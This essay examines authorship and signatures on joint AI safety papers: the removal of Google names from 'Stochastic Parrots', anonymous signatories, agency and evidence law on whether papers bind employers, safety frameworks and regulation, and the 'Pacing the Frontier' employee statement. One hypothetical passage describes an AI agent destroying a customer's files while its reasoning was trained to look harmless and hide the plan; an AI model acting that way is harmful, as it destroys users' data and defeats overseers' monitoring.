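### Five reasons for a missing name

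When a cross-lab paper has authors from three large developers but none from a fourth, the drafters may never have asked anyone there, or the researchers they asked may have declined. *Why I left Google DeepMind* suggests how often people decline when a cause might annoy their employer. The writer, a former employee, describes spending several months asking people, many of them senior, to help preserve the company's commitment against autonomous weapons, and says nearly all of them refused.

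A company can also stop its researchers from signing. It may refuse publication approval, or approve the paper and later tell its employees to remove their names. If a researcher changes jobs while the draft is circulating, the new employer may insist on its own review.

Researchers change jobs often enough to affect which company can keep them off a paper. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy, made on 28 July 2026, of the signatory list of a public statement by AI company employees. The July 2025 paper on chain of thought had two first authors, and by the date of that copy both were at OpenAI. Their coauthor Julian Michael had moved from Scale AI to Meta. If the same group had written the paper in summer 2026, OpenAI could have kept both first authors off it.

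| Why the name is missing | What the person probably thinks of the text |
|---|---|
| The drafters never asked | Unknown |
| The person declined | Disagrees, had no time, or feared the employer's reaction |
| The employer refused approval | Agrees with most of it |
| The employer ordered the name removed | Agreed with it when the authors submitted it |
| The person changed jobs | Agrees, unless the move changed their mind |

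Readers can't use the byline to tell these cases apart. Even reporters who had seen a draft of Google's recommender-systems paper could not find out why the published version credited nobody from the company.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The best-documented case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asks whether developers should keep making language models larger. It argues that training these models uses a great deal of energy and money, that nobody can properly document the huge collections of web text used to train them, and that the models reproduce the prejudices in that text. It also argues that people read meaning into the fluent output, although a model only stitches together "sequences of linguistic forms". The paper surveys earlier research and reports no experiments. Its contributors came from one company and one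 university, so it wasn't a cross-lab paper, but an employer could likewise order staff to withdraw a cross-lab paper or remove their names from it.

The paper began in September 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in four Google colleagues: her co-leader Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. In a talk about the paper, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) said that the paper cleared Google's approval process, "pub-approve", before the authors submitted it to a conference. Google employees said the same in a letter, which Vice reported in *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*.

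In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Google preferred a retraction, according to Gebru's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed flaws but told him he could only read it to her, as Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru recalled criticisms that the paper treated some topics casually and painted too bleak a picture, but no specific edits. She wrote a six-page reply asking how the authors could revise the paper. Google later said managers had been guarded because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

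Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published with one of Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it "was approved for submission and submitted" before reviewers had responded. A team from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, the authors ignored later gains in efficiency when they discussed the environmental impact of large models, and also ignored recent work on reducing bias.

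Google denied that the paper had been properly reviewed before it was approved, but didn't deny that someone had approved it. In her email, Gebru blamed the company for the delay. She had told its public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months they had asked her for updates but sent no comments.

Authors can usually meet objections like Dean's by adding references. The published version discusses efficient hardware and ways of shrinking models, though the authors may have added some of this after the dispute. The paper's main reviewers, who didn't know who had written it, finished before the story reached the press, and the conference accepted the paper in December. Dean may still have been right that the paper had gaps, but Google had offered to let it go ahead without its employees' names, which would not have filled those gaps. The offer makes more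 sense if Google mainly wanted to keep its name away from the argument.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to settle her team. She also emailed a group of colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging them to stop writing documents about diversity. On 2 December Kacholia rejected these terms, wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and said that parts of the message to colleagues did not fit how a Google manager should behave.

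Google has maintained that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. She had said she would leave at a later date, after a handover, if the company refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her employment at once, so "resigned" describes her offer better than what happened. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that within two days more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest.

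When the final version was due, on 22 January 2021, Google still didn't allow its employees to appear as authors. Of the four authors listed, Bender and McMillan-Major gave their university, and Gebru, now free to sign, gave the organisation Black in AI. The fourth is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a transparent pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had just suspended. Gebru had called her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". Google fired Mitchell in February, saying she had taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said she had raised concerns about race and gender equity.

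Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson are not on the byline of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A note at the end says that seven people wrote the paper and that an employer made some of them remove their names. The four listed authors and these three make seven, but the note names neither the employer nor the people removed. The next paragraph thanks the three in a list of twenty-six people who commented on drafts, most of whom had done nothing more. Bender named all seven authors in an earlier version of her talk of the same name (Bender, 2021).

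The byline did not show that five of the seven contributors worked for Google when they wrote the paper. Someone who read only the byline would have missed a possible conflict of interest and a sign that people inside the company shared the criticism.

### Why similar cases are hard to find

No cross-lab safety paper is well known for a note like this one. The authorship notes in the papers by Brundage, Anderljung, Sharkey, Korbak and their colleagues don't mention anyone who had to withdraw, but that is weak evidence that nobody did. Most withdrawals would happen before release, when only the contributors and their employers have the draft. Preprint servers keep every posted version, so readers can spot a name dropped in a revision but not one dropped during company review.

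The people involved also have reasons to keep quiet. A researcher who withdraws usually still works for the company and owes it confidentiality. The other authors may want to protect that researcher, or to work with the company again. In a field this small, readers could often guess who "a contributor from company C" was. Some refusals are also hard to recognise. If a manager says that a paper isn't a good use of someone's time, the researcher may not know whether the manager objects to the time it would take or to what the paper argues.

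Few of these reasons applied to the dispute at Google. The authors had already submitted the paper, two of them worked elsewhere, and Gebru had less to lose by talking because she had already lost her job. If the five Google employees had quietly removed their names in November, the paper would have come out under the names of two academics, and the press might have had nothing to report.

### Credit, consent and responsibility

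Medical journals have unusually explicit rules about authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to have made a substantial contribution to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. AI researchers needn't follow these rules, but the ideas behind them are widespread. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy found that publishers cite integrity, responsibility for accuracy and accountability as reasons a chatbot can't be an author.

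An employer can let a researcher work on a paper and then stop them from approving it. The ICMJE tells authors and editors not to disqualify contributors from authorship by denying them the chance to revise or approve the manuscript, but it has no authority over employers.

Researchers who lose their byline lose credit that they need for their next job. The remaining authors must also answer for work that other people may understand better. Díaz had studied age bias in language software, and Hutchinson bias against disabled people. They would be good people to ask about those subjects, but the paper presents them only as commenters.

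Keeping every contributor on the byline could credit some with opinions they never accepted, for example if a researcher withdraws in June and the others strengthen a recommendation in July. An author who has withdrawn may also not want to be named. A note like the one in "Stochastic Parrots", which gives only the number of authors and the reason some are unnamed, keeps them anonymous while acknowledging that the listed authors did not do all the work.

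Company reviewers can be unnamed contributors too. A reviewer who rewrites a recommendation shapes it more than a coauthor who merely agrees to it. According to the fact sheet *Non-individual entities as authors in scientific publishing*, the ICMJE neither expressly allows nor forbids a company to appear as an author. The fact sheet also describes Matheson's 2011 proposal to make a drug company one of the first three authors if it keeps control of a trial's data. This would work badly for a position paper, because readers would assume that a company on the byline endorsed the recommendations. Simonite reported a more practical suggestion, made in April 2021 by founding editors of an AI ethics journal, that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work.

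### What an anonymous signature proves

Signing anonymously is a middle course between signing openly and not signing. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list, 867 are named and 267, or 24%, are anonymous, listed only by employer. The count of named signatories includes "Roon" of OpenAI, a pseudonym well known on social media, and people who gave a single name, such as "Jun" of Google. Unlike an anonymous entry, a long-standing pseudonym has a reputation that its owner can damage by signing something foolish.

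Readers also need to know that each anonymous signer exists. Pranksters added Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute then began checking every new signatory, according to *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Organisers can check employment without publishing a name, for instance by emailing a link to a work address. However, a nervous employee may not want that message in a mailbox the employer can read.

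If the organisers check properly and nobody signs twice, 267 anonymous entries show that 267 employees of the listed companies accepted the statement. This can be valuable evidence. All four signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, so without them the letter would have shown no support from the company's current staff. But anonymity doesn't prove that a signer feared punishment, because some people dislike publicity.

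When someone signs anonymously, readers cannot judge what the signer knows. The named signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include chief scientists, but also recruiters and account executives, and an anonymous signatory from Anthropic could hold any of these jobs. Nobody can ask the signer for reasons, or notice if the signer later works on something the statement warns against. Anonymity also protects signers less at small companies. One anonymous signatory works at Imbue and another at humans&, where colleagues have far fewer people to suspect than at Google.

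Anonymity suits a short statement better than a paper, because a signatory only has to agree with a few sentences, while an author has to defend an argument. A paper could still include anonymous contributors if its named authors answer for the whole text and a line says that two researchers at company C also contributed. Mitchell's pseudonym hid very little and was mainly a protest, but it kept her on the byline.

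### How withdrawals distort apparent agreement

Withdrawals can make a group look more united than it was. In a hypothetical example, twenty researchers draft a paper. Twelve want it to say that developers should not release models whose reasoning people can't read, and eight don't. The sentence stays, and six of the eight leave. Support rises from twelve of the twenty contributors (60%) to twelve of the fourteen listed authors (86%), although nobody has changed their mind. If the last two opponents also leave, the remaining authors can truthfully say they are unanimous.

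An employer's order can have the opposite effect. Suppose all twenty researchers are still on the draft when company C tells its five employees, who all support the sentence, to remove their names. That leaves seven supporters and eight opponents, so the sentence no longer has majority support and may well be cut. Readers would then see a milder paper with no authors from C, and might conclude that C's researchers weren't interested in the subject.

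In both cases the authors could correct the impression without naming anyone by reporting how many people contributed, how many withdrew because they disagreed, and how many withdrew because an employer required it.

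## Whether a joint paper binds the authors' employers

OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer both signed the July 2025 paper on chain of thought, which recommends that developers track monitorability. A reader might conclude that OpenAI has agreed to do so. People who say that a document "binds" a company can mean quite different things:

- The company has made a contract, and the other party can sue if the company breaks it.
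- The law treats a statement as the company's own, so an opponent in court can quote it against the company even though the company promised nothing.
- The company has made a public undertaking in its own name, and customers, investors or regulators can hold it to what it said.
- People expect the company to act consistently with what its senior staff have signed. If it doesn't, it may lose their trust, but they can't sue.

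A joint paper almost never creates a contract, though it easily raises expectations. It becomes a company's public commitment only if the company adopts it. But it can be used as evidence against a company even if the company never agreed with any of it.

### Why a recommendation is not a contract

Agency law determines when one person's acts legally bind another. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of that law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the rules in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) and ordinary contract law, a company has four arguments against anyone who claims that a joint paper is a contract. First, the authors had no authority to bind the company. Second, they stated in the disclaimer that they weren't speaking for the company. Third, "developers should" is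 not a promise. Fourth, nobody gave the company anything in return, which American courts normally require before they enforce a promise.

These arguments look strong when the author is a junior researcher. For a harder case, suppose a company's chief scientist signs a paper recommending that developers keep their models' reasoning readable. The company's reviewers approve the text, and the company promotes the paper on its official account as important work by its team. A rival follows the recommendation at some expense. Two years later the company releases a cheaper model that doesn't reason in readable text, and the rival sues.

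An agent has actual authority when the company's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe the company wants the act done. Publication approval gives the chief scientist reason to believe that the company accepts publication, but not that it wants to make promises to rivals. The chief scientist's job is better evidence. A chief scientist who normally decides how the company trains its models may well have authority to keep the models' reasoning readable, but making that decision inside the company is different from promising it to an outsider.

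Apparent authority can exist even if the company has privately told the chief scientist to promise nothing. It depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the company did, so researchers can't create it by claiming to speak for their employer. But in this example, the company gave the chief scientist that title and promoted the paper. The disclaimer would normally make it unreasonable to think that the chief scientist was speaking for the company, but promoting the paper could weaken the disclaimer's effect, especially if the post left it out and described the recommendations as what "we" believe. A court might then accept that the rival reasonably took the paper for the company's opinion, though an opinion wouldn't commit the company to anything.

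Under the Restatement, a company can also be liable for a mistaken belief that someone had authority to act for it. This applies if the company carelessly caused the belief, or knew that people might act on it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A company therefore has a reason to correct a newspaper that describes its employees' paper as company policy. But the rule protects people who lose out because they thought a transaction was made on the company's behalf, and reading a paper is very unlikely to count as one.

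Even if the rival showed that the chief scientist had authority to bind the company, its claim would probably fail, because recommending a practice isn't the same as promising to follow it. If the chief scientist had written "our company will not release a model whose reasoning people can't read", the company would have to rely on the arguments about authority.

The weakest of the four arguments is that the company received nothing in return for any promise. American courts sometimes enforce such a promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it and someone did. The rival might also claim that the companies exchanged promises of restraint through their employees, but an agreement between competitors to limit their products might violate antitrust law. Both claims require a promise, and the paper doesn't contain one.

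### Whether a company can adopt the paper later

A company can also accept an unauthorised act after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. As DeMott explains in *Ratification*, the company then has the same obligations as if it had given the agent actual authority from the start. The chief scientist's employer might seem to have ratified the paper by promoting it.

Courts generally require, however, that the person acted or claimed to act for the company. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a lawsuit over an unlawful advertisement that a marketing business sent by text message. The plaintiff argued that three lenders and two other marketing companies had ratified the message. Four of the five had no agency relationship with the sender, and the sender hadn't claimed to act for them, so they had nothing to ratify. The fifth had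 such a relationship but escaped liability because it didn't know about the violation and had no information that should have made it investigate.

California jurors receive a similar test. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the agent purported to act for the company and that the company learned all the material facts. Knowledge would be easy to prove in the chief scientist's case, because the company's reviewers had read the paper. It would be much harder to prove that the chief scientist purported to act for the company, having expressly disclaimed speaking for it. The company could still lose on that point, because an employee who writes a paper in paid hours may be acting as its agent.

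Ratification still wouldn't help the rival much. It gives effect to what the agent did, and the chief scientist only gave advice. A company that ratified the paper would have advised developers to keep reasoning readable, but it would not have promised to keep its own models' reasoning readable. If it made that promise in its own announcement, the obligation would come from the announcement.

### An employee's words as evidence

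A plaintiff who can't enforce a paper may still be able to quote it in court. Judges normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. But several kinds of statement by an opponent don't count as hearsay under the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*), and three of them could cover a joint paper.

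| Kind of statement | What the plaintiff must show | Effect of a personal-capacity disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, 801(d)(2)(B) | The company showed that it accepted the statement or believed it | Little, if the company later endorsed the text |
| Authorised, 801(d)(2)(C) | The company authorised the author to speak on the subject | Helps the company |
| Employee's, 801(d)(2)(D) | The statement concerned the author's job, and the author still held it | Hardly any |

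The employee rule is the broadest. In *Bubar v. MaineHealth et al* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine quoted earlier appeals decisions under which the speaker need not be a manager or speak at the employer's request. The committee that drafted the rule wanted this result. The older test depended on authority to speak, and the committee noted that it had usually kept useful evidence out because few employers hire people to make damaging statements. The plaintiff needs some evidence of the author's job besides the paper itself, but the company's own records can supply it.

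A disclaimer about whose views a paper contains therefore doesn't address the question the court has to decide. The company would do better to argue that the subject lay outside the author's job, though that is difficult if it hired the author to study monitoring. The footnote by Korbak and colleagues could even help a plaintiff by making it easier to attribute any sentence to any employee on the byline. If authors have said they may not agree with every claim, the company can argue that its employee never made the statement at issue.

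Whether a statement can be used against an employer also depends on when the employee made it. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *02-2381 Young v. James Green Management, Inc. (59065)* (2003) quotes an appeals court that refused to admit an employee's accusation of racial discrimination because he had made it while resigning. The court reasoned that he was acting as the company's adversary, so his job no longer gave him a reason to avoid harming it. On that reasoning, a plaintiff would struggle to use Jacob Coxon's accusation against Anthropic under this rule, since he made it as he resigned. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence would be easier to use, because he was still the company's alignment science lead. According to vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, the rule doesn't cover statements that disgruntled employees make after their discharge.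 That would exclude the open letter by the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, although a plaintiff could call them as witnesses.

California's state courts are stricter than federal courts. A plaintiff there generally has to show that the company authorised the speaker to make statements on the subject, which is easier if the speaker is a senior executive. A chief scientist's paper might be admissible in both systems, but a junior researcher's only in federal court.

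Even after a court admits a statement as evidence, the company can dispute it by calling other experts or showing that the author was speculating. A request that developers "consider" something is also weak evidence for a plaintiff. A sentence about how often the company's own monitor fails would be far more damaging, but joint position papers contain few such sentences.

### Proof that a company knew of a risk

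In some lawsuits, such as those for negligence, it may matter whether the company knew, or should have known, about a danger. A paper offered only to show that the company had received a warning isn't hearsay, because the court doesn't have to accept the warning as true. A plaintiff can therefore use a passage by a university co-author as well as one by the company's own staff.

Suppose an AI agent destroys a customer's files. Its chain of thought contained no sign of the plan, because the developer had trained the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues warned of that danger in a July 2025 paper, which the developer's own reviewers had approved. The customer could use the paper to show that the developer knew of the danger before it trained the model. The customer would still have to prove that the training hid the plan and that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently.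 The developer could defend itself on the second point by quoting the same hedges that make the paper's recommendations hard to enforce.

Publication approval makes it easier to prove that a company knew about the warning, because it leaves a record of who read the paper and when. A company wouldn't gain much by refusing to review the paper, because American law generally attributes to a company what its employees know about matters important to their duties, and the employees who wrote the paper know what is in it. A plaintiff could also argue that a developer with no authors on the paper should have read such a prominent warning.

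### The personal views of William Hinman

A cryptocurrency lawsuit tested how drafts are treated when the final text carries a personal-views disclaimer. In June 2018 William Hinman, then a director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, gave a speech about digital assets. In a footnote, he said the speech expressed his own views and did "not necessarily reflect" those of the commission or its staff. But he had sent drafts to SEC colleagues, including lawyers, and received comments.

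In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs and two of its executives for selling the digital asset XRP without registering it as a security. The defendants wanted the drafts of Hinman's speech and the emails about it, partly to support their argument that they hadn't had fair notice that XRP was a security. The SEC first tried to withhold them under a privilege for government deliberations. In January 2022 Magistrate Judge Sarah Netburn ruled against the SEC, primarily because the speech had expressed Hinman's personal views, according to Law360 (2022). When the SEC asked her to reconsider, she answered that the agency "cannot now reject its own position".

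The SEC then invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made mainly to get or give legal advice. In a letter to the court, the SEC (2022) pointed out that Netburn had never ruled that Hinman developed and gave the speech in a personal capacity. It argued that the views in the speech could be his own even though the people who helped him draft it were doing their official jobs. Most company researchers who write a joint paper are in a similar position.

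Netburn (2022), in *Opinion & Order*, ruled that the comments on the speech were not privileged because their main purpose was not legal advice. Netburn also called it hypocrisy for the SEC to distance itself from the speech while claiming that its lawyers had advised on it, but did not base the ruling on that. Advice on whether a public statement is a good idea, or fits the organisation's message, isn't privileged even when a lawyer gives it. The SEC objected to the rulings, lost and handed over the documents.

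The case concerned a government speech, and the judge was deciding who could see the drafts, not whether anyone could use the speech as an admission, so it isn't a direct precedent for AI papers. Companies also can't claim the privilege for government deliberations. However, Netburn noted that in civil cases a government's attorney-client privilege is on a par with a company's, so the distinction between legal and other advice should apply to both. A company lawyer's warning that a passage might infringe copyright would probably be privileged, but the same lawyer's remark that it sounds too negative probably wouldn't be.

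Company lawyers therefore still need to read a personal-capacity paper, even if it has a disclaimer. A plaintiff might quote its factual claims against the company, use its warnings to prove that the company knew of a danger, or obtain the emails in which reviewers asked for changes. Lawyers can reduce the first two risks by steering authors away from claims about the company's own models, and the third by limiting written comments to points of law. Limiting the comments this way would leave outsiders with even less evidence of how review had changed a paper.

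### Commitments in a company's own name

A company can commit itself by publishing a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. They included all seven companies with authors on the July 2025 paper except Scale AI.

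Some of these documents are much firmer than anything in the joint paper. OpenAI wrote that "we do not deploy" models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the danger. Each company is the author of its own document, so the author's authority isn't in question. But all twelve frameworks provide for updates, so a company can often change a commitment instead of breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't use. It would have a weaker case against a company that openly announced a change.

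California has turned some of these voluntary undertakings into legal duties. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires a large frontier developer, roughly one with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework can therefore be in violation of the law.

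The company still chooses most of those rules and can word them as loosely as the joint paper's recommendations. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that one choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

Senate Bill 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about their frameworks. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The largest developers could easily afford the current maximum of $1 million per violation, so publicity may worry them more.

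A personal-capacity paper is probably not a statement by the developer, and advice about what developers should do is hard to call false. But the paper could still be used as evidence. For example, a company might announce that its monitors would catch any model planning a catastrophe, even though its own researchers have published reasons to doubt this. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could then cite their paper to challenge the company's claim that it spoke in good faith.

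The rules may change again soon. In November 2026, Moses still considered Senate Bill 53 the only current California law that does much to constrain frontier developers (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting. The attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

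In the European Union, a company can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the AI Act. The person who signs the code does so for the company, unlike a researcher who signs a joint paper. The European Commission lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the signatories. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

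The code isn't a contract, and refusing to sign it doesn't exempt a company from the act. A company that signs can rely on the code to show compliance, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement will then focus on whether the company follows it. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Employees of both companies had recommended in July 2025 that developers measure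 monitorability and publish the results. Their employers could ignore that advice without breaking any promise, but the Commission can fine a provider that gives a misleading answer to a formal request.

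## What employees' signatures reveal about their company

A joint paper can be evidence of what an employer thinks even when it doesn't bind the employer. When a company reviews its researchers' papers and lets their names appear on one, an outsider may suspect that the company finds the paper's recommendation acceptable, or even likes it. The names are weaker evidence if the company often lets staff sign things it dislikes.

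### Working back from a signature

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company favours a recommendation, and then sees that the company's researchers have signed a paper containing it. If the company favours the recommendation, there is an 80% chance that it clears them to sign, since it may still object to something else in the text. If it doesn't favour the recommendation, the chance is 40%.

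In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies whose researchers all want to sign, 30 favour the recommendation, and 24 of those let their staff sign. The other 70 don't favour it, but 28 of them let their staff sign anyway. Of the 52 companies with names on the paper, 24 favour the recommendation. Seeing employees' signatures therefore raises the chance that their company favours it from 30% to 24/52, or about 46%, so it is still slightly more likely than not that the company doesn't.

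If review is stricter, and the seventy companies that don't favour the recommendation clear staff only 10% of the time, seven of them appear on the paper instead of 28. The chance that a company appearing on the paper favours the recommendation is then 24/31, or 77%.

| Policy on signing | Clears staff if it favours the recommendation | Clears staff if it doesn't | Chance that it favours it, after a signature |
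|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards the recommendation | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Lenient review | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| Strict review | 80% | 10% | 77% |

If a company makes one decision for the whole paper, additional signatures from its employees reveal little more about its view. In that case, the eleven Google DeepMind authors on the July 2025 chain-of-thought paper reveal no more about Google's view than one would. A chief scientist's name may reveal more, because a company is likely to be stricter about what its chief scientist signs.

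Missing names are weaker evidence because outsiders don't know whether anyone asked to sign. If researchers want to sign half the time, whatever their employer thinks, finding no signatures lowers the 30% estimate to 24% under lenient review and 21% under strict review.

Strict review makes signatures a worse guide to what researchers think. Suppose two companies each employ 100 researchers, of whom 60 agree with a recommendation and would sign it if allowed. The first company favours the recommendation and the second doesn't. Under lenient review, an average of 48 people sign at the first company and 24 at the second. Under strict review, the averages are 48 and 6. A reader comparing 48 with 6 would conclude that most of the second company's researchers disagreed, although just as many agreed as at the first. Employees at the first company may also sign partly because they know it will please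 managers.

### A request from more than a thousand employees

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, allows a rough test of this reasoning because some of the companies whose staff signed it also gave their own opinions. It is a short statement rather than a cross-lab paper, and the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it.

The statement says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to pause or slow down to exist later, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134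 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they don't ask anyone to do so now.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening. The table compares these estimates with the counts in akrolsmir's copy of the list, made the same day.

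| Company | Signatories | Estimated share of staff | Company's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Did not immediately respond to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Declined to comment |

Trask's percentages are rough. He took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the statement's web page for company names. His figure for Google assumes about 10,000 employees, which fits Google DeepMind but not all of Google. The signatories include software engineers and a security chief from Google's cloud business, so the true share for DeepMind may be lower. Many employees may not have seen the statement before it came out, so a share of 2% or 10% doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed.

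The seniority of the signatories is more striking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with four of its other cofounders. So did OpenAI's most senior scientists, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google's signatories include DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and safety head Anca Dragan. Notebookcheck reports that DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg also signed. Several of Pachocki and Chen's coauthors on the July 2025 paper signed too, including Rohin Shah and Bowen Baker.

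It isn't entirely clear in what capacity they all signed. The statement's website says that the comments below it are personal and "do not necessarily represent any company's views", but it doesn't say this about the signatures. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed "in a personal capacity".

### What the signatories disagreed about

Seventy people left a public comment on the first day. The Decoder compared some of the comments in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and concluded that signing didn't mean agreement.

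The signers differ most on whether AI development should slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing down could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

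They also disagreed about who should act. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now, because voluntary commitments weren't enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", wary of governments and of companies that shape regulation to suit themselves. On China, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced, while Michael Thiessen of Google pointed to China's interest in collaborating on safety.

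The word "pace" had no agreed meaning. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant putting more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would involve.

People with strong or unusual opinions are probably more likely to comment, so the seventy who did may not represent the rest. But their comments show how little anyone can infer about a signatory beyond support for the request. It would be a mistake to treat Gao's comment as evidence of what Song believes, and a bigger one to treat it as OpenAI's position.

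### What the companies said for themselves

Anthropic told reporters that it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June, so an outsider could have been almost certain that the company favoured the request before anyone signed. Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, and they added little to what outsiders already knew about the company's view.

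OpenAI's endorsement was less direct, supporting the request in substance without mentioning the petition. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, the company said that AI development might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on tools for doing so.

Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement after it went live, which makes it look as though the employees spoke first. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. He might have meant that OpenAI's policy staff negotiated the wording, or that researchers helped with the draft on their own initiative.

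The difference matters because, in the invented example, the company decides whether to approve a text that other people wrote. If policy staff helped write the request, OpenAI almost certainly favoured it, and 330 employees signed something their employer had already made acceptable to itself. Their signatures would still show that they agreed, but not that they would have asked for the same thing on their own. If the researchers drafted it, the text is better evidence of their own judgement. Either way, the company's later endorsement did not create the kind of obligation that ratification can, because the statement contains no promises.

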